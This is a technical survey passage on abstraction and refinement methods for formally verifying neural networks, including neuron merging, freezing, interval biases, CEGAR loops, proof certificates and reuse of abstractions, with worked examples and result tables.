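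Ladner and Althoff describe a bucket as replacing its neurons with a single neuron whose constant output is v, but v doesn't appear in the formula. Each deleted neuron contributes its own range multiplied by its own weight, so the error depends on which neurons the method deletes but not on how it groups them. The method could delete a neuron with a narrow range on its own just as safely.

The method works well when neurons' values vary little over R, but similarity between neurons doesn't help it. Suppose a second neuron b′ is identical to b and the output is b − b′, which is always 0. Merging the two by adding their outgoing weights would give exactly 0. Deleting both on R gives [0, 0.2] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 0.2], because replacing the neurons with separate intervals loses the fact that their values are always equal.

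### Choosing the buckets and the tolerance

Static buckets are at the limits of the activation function, which are 0 and 1 for sigmoid and −1 and 1 for hyperbolic tangent. ReLU has no upper limit, so it gets a single bucket at 0. With δ = 0, this bucket removes exactly the neurons that the computed ranges show to be always off, as REDNet does. It usually keeps always-on neurons, which REDNet would merge.

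Dynamic buckets can be centred anywhere. The method takes the midpoint of each neuron's range as a possible centre, ensures the buckets don't overlap, and keeps only those with more than one neuron. On R the midpoints are 0 for a and 0.1 for b. With δ = 0.1, the bucket around 0.1 covers [0, 0.2] and contains both neurons, so half the tolerance is enough to remove the whole layer.

A user can't easily tell in advance how many neurons a given δ will remove, so Ladner and Althoff's program takes a target share of neurons to keep and searches for a suitable δ in each layer. It raises an upper limit for δ tenfold at a time until the layer is small enough, then narrows δ down by binary search. The program starts with a target that leaves a very small network and raises the target if the proof fails.

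The search as printed may keep halving δ forever on ReLU networks. If 60% of a layer's neurons are always off, the bucket at 0 contains them however small δ is, so no δ leaves 80% of the layer. Limiting the number of steps solves this, and the resulting network is at least as accurate as the one the user asked for, because the additional neurons removed contributed nothing.

### Results for different radii and tolerances

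Ladner and Althoff implemented the method in CORA, a toolbox for computing sets of possible outputs. The measurements below come from the 2024 preprint of their paper, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In each image experiment, they used 100 images that the network classified correctly, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The MNISTFC networks, from the verification competition, have two, four or six hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the method removed 85% to 95% of the neurons on average, and more from later layers than earlier ones. The reduced networks were still precise enough to verify all the images. REDNet removed only 35% from an MNIST network of the same shape. REDNet can fold always-on neurons as well as delete always-off ones, so a larger radius in its queries could explain the gap.

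In a second experiment, Ladner and Althoff varied the radius ε and the tolerance δ on two MNIST networks from the ERAN collection. Each network has six layers of 200 neurons, and one uses sigmoid activations while the other uses ReLU. In the table, "verified" means the share of images verifiable with CORA on the original network that CORA could also verify on the reduced network.

| ε | δ | Sigmoid: neurons removed | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons removed | ReLU: verified |
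|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 98% | 68.6% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 72.2% | 100% | 71.5% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 41.2% | 100% | 71.2% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 83.6% | 94% | 64.0% | 95% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 69.7% | 99% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.0001 | 40.0% | 100% | 65.1% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 76.1% | 69% | 45.0% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 63.0% | 99% | 45.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 36.2% | 100% | 43.8% | 100% |

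For the sigmoid network, a larger δ makes the abstraction smaller but less precise. At ε = 0.005, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 removed another 13% of the neurons but lost almost a third of the proofs. For the ReLU network, even δ = 0.0001 removed nearly as many neurons as any larger value, because most of the deleted neurons were always off. The method then does little more than exact removal. Setting δ to 0.1 lost up to 24% of the proofs without making the network noticeably smaller. At ε = 0.001, the network was even larger than with δ = 0.01, because deleting too much in early layers widens the ranges in later ones, where fewer neurons then fit into the bucket.

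A larger radius weakens the method in a similar way. In the running example, the largest value of x1 − x2 within ε of (0.5, 0.9) is 2ε − 0.4, so a stays off only while ε is at most 0.2. The upper end of b's range is 0.05 + 1.5ε, which is 0.2 for ε = 0.1 but 0.5 for ε = 0.3. As ε grows, fewer neurons are stable and fewer have a range that fits into a bucket of width 2δ. Raising δ to catch them adds error, because deleting neurons can widen a later neuron's bias interval by as much as

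2δ·Σ|wᵢ|.

If the method deletes 100 neurons with weights of size 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the interval can be 0.2 wide. This added width carries into the next layer's ranges, so the effect compounds with depth.

The results also depend heavily on the network, even among networks that classify the same kind of digits. At ε = 0.01, the MNISTFC networks lost at least 85% of their neurons, while the ReLU network in the table lost only 45% at ε = 0.005.

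Verification time fell roughly in line with the number of neurons. These queries were already easy, since CORA took 0.97 seconds per image on the original sigmoid network. For one difficult image with ε = 0.01, the proof succeeded only when at least 30% of the neurons remained. CORA passes one set through the network, so the computation it needs depends directly on the size of the layers. A branch-and-bound tool spends much of its time on case splits, so the same reduction might reduce its running time less, as happened with REDNet and α,β-CROWN.

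### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. Where neighbouring patches look alike, as in a blue sky or on the plain background of a traffic sign, the outputs are nearly equal, which lets Ladner and Althoff remove many neurons at once. A convolutional layer can be written as an ordinary layer whose weight matrix contains many zeros and repeated entries, so the four steps and the soundness proof apply unchanged.

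Neurons that represent the sky in an image rarely have values at a limit of the activation function, so static buckets miss them. On a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, static buckets removed hardly any neurons, while dynamic buckets removed most of the second layer and CORA could still verify the images. Three CIFAR-10 networks from another competition benchmark have two convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. With ε = 0.01 and an automatically chosen δ, the method removed about 90% of their neurons on average. One of the later layers shrank to about the same number of neurons in all three networks, despite starting at different sizes. Ashok and colleagues saw the same pattern when they clustered neurons by their activations on MNIST.

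Ladner and Althoff also reduce the image itself. They place extra layers in front of the network that copy the image unchanged, then apply their method to these layers. In a photograph of a truck with ε = 0.01, all 3,072 color values fell into 21 buckets. Drawing each value as the centre of its bucket reduces the number of different colors from 983 to 178. They compare the result to an image made of superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels treated as one.

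This comparison describes the image better than it describes the calculation. The bias formula replaces each deleted pixel with its own fixed interval, so the network no longer tracks how that pixel varies within the box. The similarity of neighbouring pixels matters only because a dynamic bucket must contain more than one neuron. But on the convolutional sigmoid network, only 28 of the 784 input neurons remained on average, and the total time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds per image. CORA's zonotopes need a separate direction for each input that varies, so fewer varying inputs reduce the computation in every later step.

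*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), by Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, also adapts abstraction to convolutional networks. Zhong and colleagues cite it among the methods that speed up verification by over-approximating the whole network.

### Freezing a neuron at one end of its range

Interval biases keep both ends of a neuron's range. To check only whether the output can exceed a threshold, one end is enough. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) sorts neurons by their effect on the output, as Elboher and colleagues do, but uses only two classes, inc and dec. Splitting therefore at most doubles the number of hidden neurons instead of quadrupling it. Neurons of the same class can merge by the same rule as before.

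The method's second operation, Freeze, replaces a neuron with a constant. This constant is the neuron's upper bound over the region for an inc neuron and its lower bound for a dec neuron, so the output can only rise. The method then multiplies the constant by the neuron's outgoing weights, adds the results to the biases of the next layer, and deletes the neuron. In an example from the paper, the original network outputs 5 at the input (1, 1). Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

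Freezing also succeeds on R, where merging failed. Neuron a is inc and its upper bound on R is 0, so freezing it at 0 gives y = b and proves the query. Freezing b as well would make y the constant 0.2, which is still below the threshold.

Liu and colleagues state the resulting inequality, N(x) ≤ N̄(x), for each input x. For Freeze, "each input" must mean each input in the region, because the bounds are valid only there. Freezing even one neuron therefore makes an input-independent abstraction region-specific.

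Computing new bounds after every step would be slow, so the program computes them once, on the original network. Liu and colleagues prove that reusing these bounds is sound, even though merging neurons in an early layer can push later neurons above their original upper bounds. Any mixture of freezing and merging gives the same network as a reordered sequence that does all the freezing first, from the last hidden layer backwards, and then all the merging. Freezing a neuron changes nothing in earlier layers, so each layer's original bounds are still correct when the freezing reaches it.

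**Choosing between freezing and merging.** At each step, the program picks the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint and estimates how much accuracy would be lost by freezing or merging it. The estimate for freezing is half the width of the neuron's range. For merging, the program multiplies the relative change in each neuron's incoming weights by the midpoint of that neuron's range and adds up the results. It decides when to stop using the same sample test as Elboher and colleagues' indicator-guided method.

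The estimate for merging can be badly wrong, as the running example shows. On R, the program picks a, whose midpoint is 0. Freezing a has an estimated loss of 0, which is correct. Merging changes a's incoming weights by a quarter, but multiplying this by the midpoint gives 0, and b's weights don't change. The estimated loss is therefore also 0, although merging raises the output by up to 0.2. As printed, the algorithm freezes a neuron only if freezing has a strictly lower estimated loss than merging, so it merges a and b and produces the network on which the query can't be proved. Preferring Freeze in a tie would avoid the mistake here. A better estimate would use the values of the merged neuron, since the next layer receives these.

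Liu and colleagues built both operations, and a way to undo them, into a tool called NARv. On ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% for Marabou and up to 78.0% for Planet, another complete verifier.

Freeze produces a network whose weights and biases are ordinary numbers, so any verifier for such networks can take it as input. Ladner and Althoff's network has intervals as biases, so it first needs a small conversion that turns each interval into an extra input, which can take any value in that interval. But their network bounds the output on both sides, while a frozen network bounds it on only one.

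### Proofs that another program can check

All these methods rely on software that computes bounds, deletes neurons and adjusts biases. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a false proof. Such errors are a general concern in verification, and the usual remedy, described in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, reliable program can check. A counterexample needs no such proof, because anyone can check it by running the network on it.

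A version of Marabou already writes such proofs. Each is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split a ReLU neuron into its two cases, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But a proof about an abstract network says nothing about the original unless someone also proves that the abstraction is correct. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* supplies this missing part for Ladner and Althoff's method. The complete certificate has two components:

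- a proof that no input in the region gives a bad output on the abstract network
- a proof that if this is true of the abstract network, it is also true of the original

Together, the two components imply that the original network has the property. They are independent, so one can combine any verifier that produces proofs with any abstraction method that can prove the second component.

For merge buckets, the second component can follow the construction layer by layer. The construction starts from the original network and reduces one layer at a time, and the possible outputs after each reduction include all those from before it. For this to hold at each layer, the remaining neurons must keep their original weights, the ranges of the deleted neurons must be valid, and the new bias intervals must contain those ranges multiplied by the outgoing weights. These conditions are easy to check by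 arithmetic, without splitting into cases.

In the running example, the certificate consists of two inequalities. The first is x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which shows that b stays below 0.3. The second is x1 − x2 ≤ 0.6 − 0.8 < 0, which shows that a is always 0 on R, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on R. A checker can confirm both without knowing how the program found the reduced network.

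Writing proofs slows a verifier down, because it has to store every step and switch off some optimizations. The proposed algorithm therefore first uses any verifier to try to verify the abstract network without recording a proof. It runs a verifier that writes proofs, and generates the two components, only if this succeeds. If the attempt fails or the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, the algorithm makes the abstract network more exact and starts again.

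To keep the arithmetic simple, this version represents the possible values of each layer as a box instead of a zonotope. Boxes lose the relations between neurons, so the ranges will often be wider than those CORA could compute with zonotopes, and fewer neurons will fit into a bucket of a given tolerance. The 2025 paper presents the framework as work in progress, with implementation and evaluation left for later. It predicts that the certificates will be considerably smaller than proofs about the original network, but this depends on how many case splits the abstract network still needs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shrinks the verifier's own proofs instead, which adds 7% to 20% to the running time.

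## Refining an abstraction that is too coarse

A spurious counterexample leaves a query undecided. Elboher and colleagues deal with this by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from the verification of hand-written systems. It works as a loop:

1. The verifier checks the abstract network. If it finds no counterexample, the property also holds for the original network, and the loop ends.
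2. If it finds a counterexample x, the program runs the original network on x. If x violates the property there too, the property is false, and the loop ends.
3. If x is spurious, the program restores one or more merged neurons and returns to step 1.

The program does all its merging before the loop starts, so each round only restores neurons. After finitely many rounds, the abstract network computes the same function as the original, and a counterexample can no longer be spurious. The loop therefore always reaches an answer if the verifier does. In the worst case, however, the loop takes longer than checking the original directly, because the verifier also has to check every earlier abstract network.

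In the running example, the merged network 2b has a spurious counterexample to "y ≤ 0.3 on R" at (0.6, 0.8), so the program undoes the merge. This restores neuron a's weight of −1 on x2 and each neuron's outgoing weight of 1, so the network is y = a + b again. Its maximum on R is 0.2, so the verifier proves the query in the second round. Here abstraction only added work, because there was just one merge to undo. The loop saves time when the verifier can settle the query while many merges are still in place.

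### Choosing which neuron to restore

Elboher and colleagues look for an original neuron v that its merged neuron v̄ represents badly at the counterexample x. For each incoming connection of v, they compute

|w − w̄| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|,

where w and w̄ are the connection's weights in the original and abstract networks. The neuron with the largest product is split off from its group. At (0.6, 0.8), neuron a is 0 and the merged neuron is 0.2, while their weights on x2 differ by 0.5, so a scores 0.1. Neuron b has the same weights as the merged neuron and scores 0.

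When three neurons are merged, the rule can undo only part of the merge. Suppose their incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). At the counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. The first neuron scores 3·3 = 9, the second 0 and the third 2·2 = 4. The program restores the first neuron and keeps the other two merged.

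The difference in values alone would not be enough, because it may come from merges in earlier layers, which splitting this neuron would not undo. But the rule does not take outgoing weights into account. If the first neuron had an outgoing weight of 0.1 and the third a weight of 5, their errors would add 0.3 and 10 to the output, and the rule would still restore the first. A poor choice adds extra rounds but does not affect soundness, since every grouping of neurons with matching labels gives an upper bound on N.

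Liu and colleagues' method can freeze a neuron at a constant or merge it with another, so their refinement must be able to undo both. For a frozen neuron, they estimate the gain from restoring it as the difference between its true value at x and the constant. For a merged neuron, they compare its value with those of the original neurons, but the printed formula is ambiguous. If it subtracts the merged value only once from the sum of the original values, the merge of a and b scores |0 + 0.2 − 0.2| = 0, and the program finds nothing to restore. Subtracting it from each original value gives 0.2, which is the actual error in the output.

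One split may not be enough to remove the counterexample. The algorithm printed in Elboher and colleagues' paper calls the verifier again after every refinement step. Liu and colleagues instead keep restoring neurons until x no longer violates the property. Their method makes fewer verifier calls, and testing one point takes very little time.

### The order of restoration

Liu and colleagues show that the order of merges can change the abstract weights when the merges affect neighbouring layers. Elboher and colleagues treat these weights as depending only on the final grouping, which is true within one layer. Suppose neurons u1 and u2 feed p and q, and all four are inc. The weights from u1 are 3 to p and 1 to q, and those from u2 are 1 to p and 3 to q. Merging u1 and u2 first gives a weight of 4 to each of p and q, and merging p and q then leaves a weight of 4. Merging p and q first gives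 a weight of 3 from each of u1 and u2, and merging u1 and u2 then gives a weight of 6.

Both results are sound, but undoing merges in the wrong order can make an abstraction coarser. Suppose the program merged u1 and u2 first and later restores them while p and q are still merged. The recomputed weights are both 3. If u1 and u2 always have equal values, the merged neuron they feed receives 6 times that value instead of 4 times.

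To prevent this, Liu and colleagues record which steps depend on which in a graph, and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it. In this case p and q have to come back first. Similarly, the program can't restore a frozen neuron while an earlier layer is still abstract. The constant came from bounds on the original network, and merged neurons in earlier layers could push the restored neuron above it. With this restriction, each refined network N̄′ satisfies

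N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x)

for every input x that the abstraction covers.

### Measured gain over the earlier method

Liu and colleagues compared their tool, NARv, with both versions of Elboher and colleagues' method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each radius. All three used Marabou, with a one-hour limit per query. The figures are from the 2022 preprint.

| ε | Solved: NARv | Solved: indicator-guided | Solved: saturation | Average time: NARv | Average time: indicator-guided | Average time: saturation |
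|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 50 s | 629 s | 1,373 s |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 88 s | 1,185 s | 1,980 s |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 105 s | 2,331 s | 2,836 s |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 169 s | 2,742 s | 3,035 s |

The earlier method took 12.6 to 27.6 times as long as NARv on average. Liu and colleagues subtract 1 from each ratio and call NARv "11.6–26.6 times faster". The averages appear to count each unsolved query as taking the full time limit, so a longer limit could have made the gap larger.

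The experiment compares whole tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the refinement rule. NARv also starts from a smaller split network and can freeze neurons. Its final abstract networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, compared with 684 to 887 for the earlier method and 300 in the original networks. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the earlier method's initial fourfold splitting.

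The indicator-guided version also did better than abstraction to saturation at every radius. Elboher and colleagues found the reverse, but they counted only Marabou's solving time, a measure that favours methods needing many rounds of refinement.

### Carrying over what the solver has learned

A refined network may differ from the previous one in a single neuron, yet the verifier normally starts again from the beginning. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse part of its earlier work. Marabou searches a tree in which each branching sets one ReLU neuron to active or inactive, and it closes a branch once it has shown that the branch contains no counterexample. Suppose it closes the branch where a merged inc neuron v is active, and refinement then splits v into v1 and v2. The method records that

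v1 is inactive or v2 is inactive.

If the solver later sets v1 to active, it can immediately set v2 to inactive. For a dec neuron, if the inactive branch closes, at least one of v1 and v2 must be active.

To see why this is sound, suppose the refined network had a counterexample with v1 and v2 both active. The incoming weights of v are at least as large as theirs, so v would be active at the same input. The more abstract network's output would be at least as high, so this input would have been a counterexample in the branch the solver closed. The same argument works if only one of v1 and v2 is active, so the method could set both to inactive, which would rule out more cases than the published clause.

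A closed branch usually also involves decisions about other neurons. The clause then applies only if the solver has made the same decisions in the earlier layers and in v's own layer. The solver must also have set every inc neuron in later layers to active and every dec neuron there to inactive. For a merge near the input, this can take many decisions. In the running example, no clause carries over because the merged neuron is active at the spurious counterexample and its active branch never closes.

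Elboher, Cohen and Katz tested an abstraction method with and without residual reasoning on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, 900 for robustness and 180 for safety properties, with a two-hour limit per query. The version with residual reasoning timed out on 102 queries, compared with 125 for the version without it. It solved 28 queries that the other version didn't, and missed 5 that the other solved. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties.

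The average number of search states fell by 21.5%, from 7.2 to 5.6. These trees are small, which limits how much pruning can save. The extra bookkeeping took 82 of 885 seconds on average. It also requires changes inside the verifier, so users can't simply switch to a different one, as they can with the basic loop.

### Tightening the property

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* addresses abstract networks so coarse that the loop keeps producing spurious counterexamples. Its tool, CEGARETTE, raises the property's threshold c by an amount d that the abstraction is certain to add to the output. In the paper's example, the network is N(x) = 34x for x between 20 and 21, merging gives N̄(x) = 70x, and the property is y ≤ 800, which N̄ violates at every input. The highest value of N is 714 and the lowest value of N̄ is 1,400, so CEGARETTE raises the threshold by the difference,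 686, to 1,486. N̄ never exceeds 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

But the calculation has already established that N is at most 714, which proves y ≤ 800 without any abstraction. The same problem affects every query, given how the tool computes d. Let u be the upper bound on N and l the lower bound on N̄, so that d = l − u if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If u ≤ c, the bound on the original network has settled the query. If u > c and d is positive, then

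N̄(x) ≥ l = u + d > c + d for every x in the region,

so the abstract network violates the tightened property everywhere. Raising the threshold can therefore help only with queries that the bounds on the original network already prove.

Bounding the difference N̄(x) − N(x) at each input would avoid this limitation. In the running example with x1 in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [0.1, 0.2], the abstract network reaches 1.9, so the proof of y ≤ 1.87 fails. The difference between the networks is 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.05 here, so the threshold can rise from 1.87 to 1.92 and the proof succeeds. CEGARETTE would compute 1.4 − 1.85, which is negative, and leave the threshold unchanged.

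The experiments used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 20 robustness properties each and a two-hour limit, and three MNIST networks with a three-day limit. The MNIST queries covered 30 images and radii from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers first discarded a query if any of 10,000 random samples was misclassified. For the queries that both methods solved, the last two columns of the table count how many each method solved in fewer refinement steps than the other.

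| Networks | Hidden neurons | Solved: original loop | Solved: CEGARETTE | Fewer steps: original loop | Fewer steps: CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 397 | 851 | 73 | 2 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | 144 | 396 | 576 | 1 | 283 |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 320 | 230 | 718 | 0 | 133 |
| MNIST, 15 hidden layers | 224 | 595 | 529 | 6 | 51 |
| Total | | 1,618 | 2,674 | 80 | 469 |

CEGARETTE solved 65% more queries overall but fewer on the deepest network, which the paper attributes to small changes in a query altering the solver's search. The gain on ACAS Xu depended on the method used to bound the outputs. With plain intervals, CEGARETTE solved 397 queries, the same number as the original loop. It solved 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with another method that tracks linear relations. These results are consistent with the bounds themselves proving the additional queries. A fairer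 baseline would first compute the same bounds on the original network, then run the refinement loop only on the queries that the bounds don't resolve.

The baseline results also differ between the two papers, so their gains aren't directly comparable. With the same two-hour limit, the original loop solved 784 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries in the residual reasoning experiments but only 397 here.

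### Refinement in input-specific methods

LiNNA, the tool that replaces neurons with weighted sums of others, can also restore them. Chau and colleagues count an input as a counterexample if the abstract network gives it a different label from the original. To restore a neuron, LiNNA removes the outgoing weight it had added to the basis neurons, gives the neuron its own outgoing weights back, and adapts its incoming weights to any replacements in the preceding layer. It can restore any removed neuron, not just the most recent one. There are three rules for choosing:

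- **Difference-guided:** restore the neuron whose value at the counterexample differs most from the weighted sum that replaced it.
- **Gradient-guided:** also use the gradient of the output error to estimate whether the replacement's value should rise or fall.
- **Look-ahead:** try restoring each removed neuron in turn and keep the one that brings the output closest to the original's.

In the running example, LiNNA replaced neuron a with two thirds of b, giving y′ = 5/3·b. For the input (0.9, 0.3), a is 0.6 but its replacement is 0.5. Restoring neuron a reduces b's outgoing weight from 5/3 to 1 and raises the output from 1.25 to the correct 1.35.

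As printed, the gradient rule can give a higher score when restoring a neuron would hurt than when it would help. The rule takes the difference between the neuron's replacement and its true value, before and after a small step that reduces the output error, and multiplies the two differences. Suppose the true value is 0 and the replacement is 1. If the step lowers the replacement to 0.9, restoring the neuron would help, and the score is 0.9. If the step raises the replacement to 1.1, restoring the neuron would move the output the wrong way, but the score is 1.1.

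Chau and colleagues removed half the neurons from several MNIST networks and repaired 1,000 counterexamples for each. Look-ahead had to restore a median of only one or two neurons per image. The gradient rule needed noticeably more, and the difference rule the most. Look-ahead took about 4 seconds per image on average, the gradient rule 1 second and the difference rule less than 1 second.

They also tested whether it helps to abstract too far and then refine. They removed between 20% and 90% of the neurons from a 5×100 MNIST network, restored 10% of the neurons, and compared the result with a network that LiNNA had reduced directly to the same size. The refined network was more accurate on test images with the difference rule, but not with the other two rules. Chau and colleagues suggest that refinement helps because it uses a different criterion from the original abstraction and can focus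 on the inputs at hand. LiNNA's recommended version picks its basis neurons without checking how well they reproduce the others, so refinement may be correcting poor initial choices.

Ladner and Althoff's program refines the abstraction without needing a counterexample. After each failed proof, it keeps a larger share of the neurons, if necessary until it reaches the original network. This suits a verifier such as CORA, which may fail without identifying a specific input. However, the program can't identify which neuron caused the failure, so it makes the whole abstraction more exact.

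### What refinement does to other queries

A counterexample comes from one region and one property, so the neurons it brings back are those that matter for that query. Consider a network with non-negative inputs and three hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2).

Merging all three gives 3·ReLU(x1 + x2). At (0, 1) and at (1, 0), this outputs 3 instead of the correct 2. Suppose the first query concerns a small region around (0, 1). Elboher and colleagues' rule restores ReLU(x1), which gives

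N̄′(x) = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

This is exact at (0, 1) but still outputs 3 at (1, 0). If a second query around (1, 0) starts from N̄′ and also needs an exact value, the rule restores ReLU(x2), which returns the network to its full size. Restarting from the fully merged network would have required only two neurons.

The refined network N̄′ remains sound for the second query because it is an upper bound on N for all non-negative inputs, including those far from the counterexample. It is also nowhere looser than the network before refinement. However, it is larger, with an extra neuron that was necessary only for the first query. A user can avoid this by saving the fully merged network and starting each query from it, though this means repeating some refinement.

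If the network also contains frozen neurons, the bound holds outside the chosen region only after the program has restored all of them.

Reusing information about a query is riskier than reusing the network. A branch that the solver closed for one region may contain a counterexample in another, and the amount d by which CEGARETTE raises the threshold is valid only within the region used to compute it. Reusing either for an unrelated query could produce a false proof. Both remain valid on a smaller region inside the first if the networks are the same and, for the closed branches, the threshold is no lower.

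LiNNA's refinement can make the output worse on other inputs, because the replacements for removed neurons can be too high or too low. If one replacement is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low, and both have an outgoing weight of 1, the errors cancel. Restoring only one of the neurons then leaves the output off by 0.1. A repair fitted closely to one image may also help less on others. Look-ahead needed to restore the fewest neurons to repair the abstraction on individual images, but the difference rule gave higher accuracy on the test set.

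## Reusing an abstraction for other images and properties

Checking a test set, or a list of requirements for one controller, takes many queries about the same network. A program can build a new abstraction for each query or share one among them. Sharing reduces the time spent building abstractions, but a shared abstraction is usually larger or less precise than one built for a single query.

### Which queries can share an abstraction

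Elboher and colleagues' abstract network N̄ stays valid for any image, radius or threshold, as long as the output y is the same. It also works for weaker properties. Suppose the correct label is 3 and y adds up the amounts by which the other nine digits outscore the 3. Each amount is at most y, so a proof that N̄'s output never exceeds 0 on a region also proves that the network never mistakes a 3 for an 8 there. An abstract network built only to compare 3 and 8 might give a tighter bound.

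Elboher and colleagues' ACAS Xu robustness queries each compare two of five advisories. There are 5·4 = 20 ordered pairs, so 20 abstract networks would be enough for any number of such queries about one original network. Reusing these networks may not save much time, because choosing the merges is already fast. Reuse could help more with certificates, since a checker would need to confirm N(x) ≤ N̄(x) only once for all queries about the same y.

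A network with interval weights can be reused even more widely, for any input and any output property, though its bounds can be too loose to prove anything. Ladner and Althoff point out that a later interval method by Boudardara and colleagues could shrink the ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons, but the output sets had a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

A region-specific abstraction is also valid for any subset of its region. If it bounds the outputs from both sides, as Ladner and Althoff's does, it can also be used to check other output properties. A network with frozen neurons gives only an upper bound on one output, so a user can change the threshold on that output but can't check a different output.

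Sample-based abstractions are the hardest to reuse safely. Ashok and colleagues clustered the neurons once and used the result for 200 images, but they measured the distance ε between neurons only at the samples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for other inputs. The clusters can be reused if the program computes a new ε for the box around each image.

In the running example, suppose b represents both a and b. On the box around (1, 0), the two neurons differ by at most 0.05, and lifting gives a fairly tight range of 1.65 to 2.05 for y. On R, they differ by up to 0.2, and the lifted upper bound is 2·0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too high to prove y ≤ 0.3. Both bounds are sound, but the grouping is useful only for the first query.

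| Abstraction | Inputs covered | Output properties covered |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from merged weights | All non-negative inputs | Any threshold for the same y, and weaker properties |
| Interval weights | All inputs | Any |
| Interval biases | Subsets of the chosen region | Any |
| Frozen neurons | Subsets of the chosen region | Any threshold for the same y, and weaker properties |
| Clusters from samples | The samples, or a region with a newly computed ε | Any |

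### Using a network on parts of its region

Ladner and Althoff state, as a corollary of their soundness theorem, that a network reduced for one input region can be reused for any subset of that region. This works because the reduced network relies on a range for each deleted neuron, and a range that holds for every input in the region also holds for every input in the subset.

An abstraction can be reused in the search for the largest radius at which an image is robust, which usually takes a series of queries. In the running example, neuron a stays off for every radius up to 0.2 around (0.5, 0.9), so a program can build the network y = b once, for radius 0.2, and use it for all smaller radii. The maximum of b at radius ε is 0.05 + 1.5ε, so the property y ≤ 0.3 holds up to ε = 1/6.

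A branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a region into parts, can use the same reduced network on all of them. Ladner and Althoff tried this on one ACAS Xu property, repeatedly splitting the input region along the dimension to which the output was most sensitive. Reducing the network once, for the whole region, removed 38.7% of its neurons. The average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time for the reduction.

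The rule applies to subsets of any shape. If a verifier splits on whether a neuron is active, each case covers a subset of the original region, though generally not a box or a zonotope. The verifier can split only on neurons that are still in the reduced network.

Splitting doesn't remove the error from deleted neurons, because their intervals stay as wide as they were for the whole region. In the version of the running example with both a and b deleted, the output is always the interval [0, 0.2]. On the part of R with x1 in [0.4, 0.5] and x2 in [0.9, 1], the true maximum is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The reduced network gives an upper bound of 0.2 there, so the verifier can't prove y ≤ 0.1 however finely it splits this part. The network y = b, which is exact on R, gives 0.05. If splitting stops helping, the program has to build a new abstraction for the smaller part.

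A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly as the machine moves. To verify the whole system, a program computes the set of states the machine may be in, passes this set through the network to get the possible control signals, and uses the equations of motion to find the possible states at the next step. Branch and bound is awkward here because it splits the set into parts, and the program has to follow each part through the equations of motion and may have to split it again at the next step.

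Ladner and Althoff tested reuse on a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that has to settle at a given altitude. In simulations its state barely changed over the last second. They took the set of possible states at 4 seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5 because it still oscillated slightly, and reduced the controller network for this larger set. At each later step, the program used the reduced network if the current states lay inside the enlarged set and the original network otherwise. The reduced network was usable in 60% of the remaining steps, and whenever the states left the enlarged set, they were back inside after one step. The computed sets were only insignificantly larger than without the reduction. Ladner and Althoff don't give a running time for this test, so we can't tell how much time reuse saved.

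**Export to another verifier.** A user can also save the reduced network and check it with a different tool, after turning the interval biases into extra inputs. The user also has to save the region where the reduced network is valid, because it can't be determined from the weights.

### Explaining a prediction with many related queries

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* needs hundreds of queries per image to find a set of pixels that guarantees the image's label when held fixed. This set is called a sufficient explanation, and it is minimal if removing any pixel would break the guarantee.

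The standard method starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free one pixel at a time. If the verifier proves that the label still can't change, the pixel stays free; otherwise it remains in the explanation. An MNIST image takes 784 queries, and the later ones are harder because more pixels can vary.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds this up with Ladner and Althoff's abstraction. The program first keeps 10% of the neurons. If the proof fails and the counterexample is spurious, it keeps 20%, and so on up to the full network. For the next pixel, it starts with the percentage that last succeeded. It still builds a new abstract network for every query, because freeing another pixel enlarges the input region beyond what the previous network covers.

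Under the subset rule, one abstract network could serve all the queries, because their input regions all lie inside the box where every pixel can vary. But it would have to account for every neuron's full range of values over that box. In the early queries, only a few pixels vary and most neurons' values hardly change, so an abstraction built for one of those queries can be much smaller.

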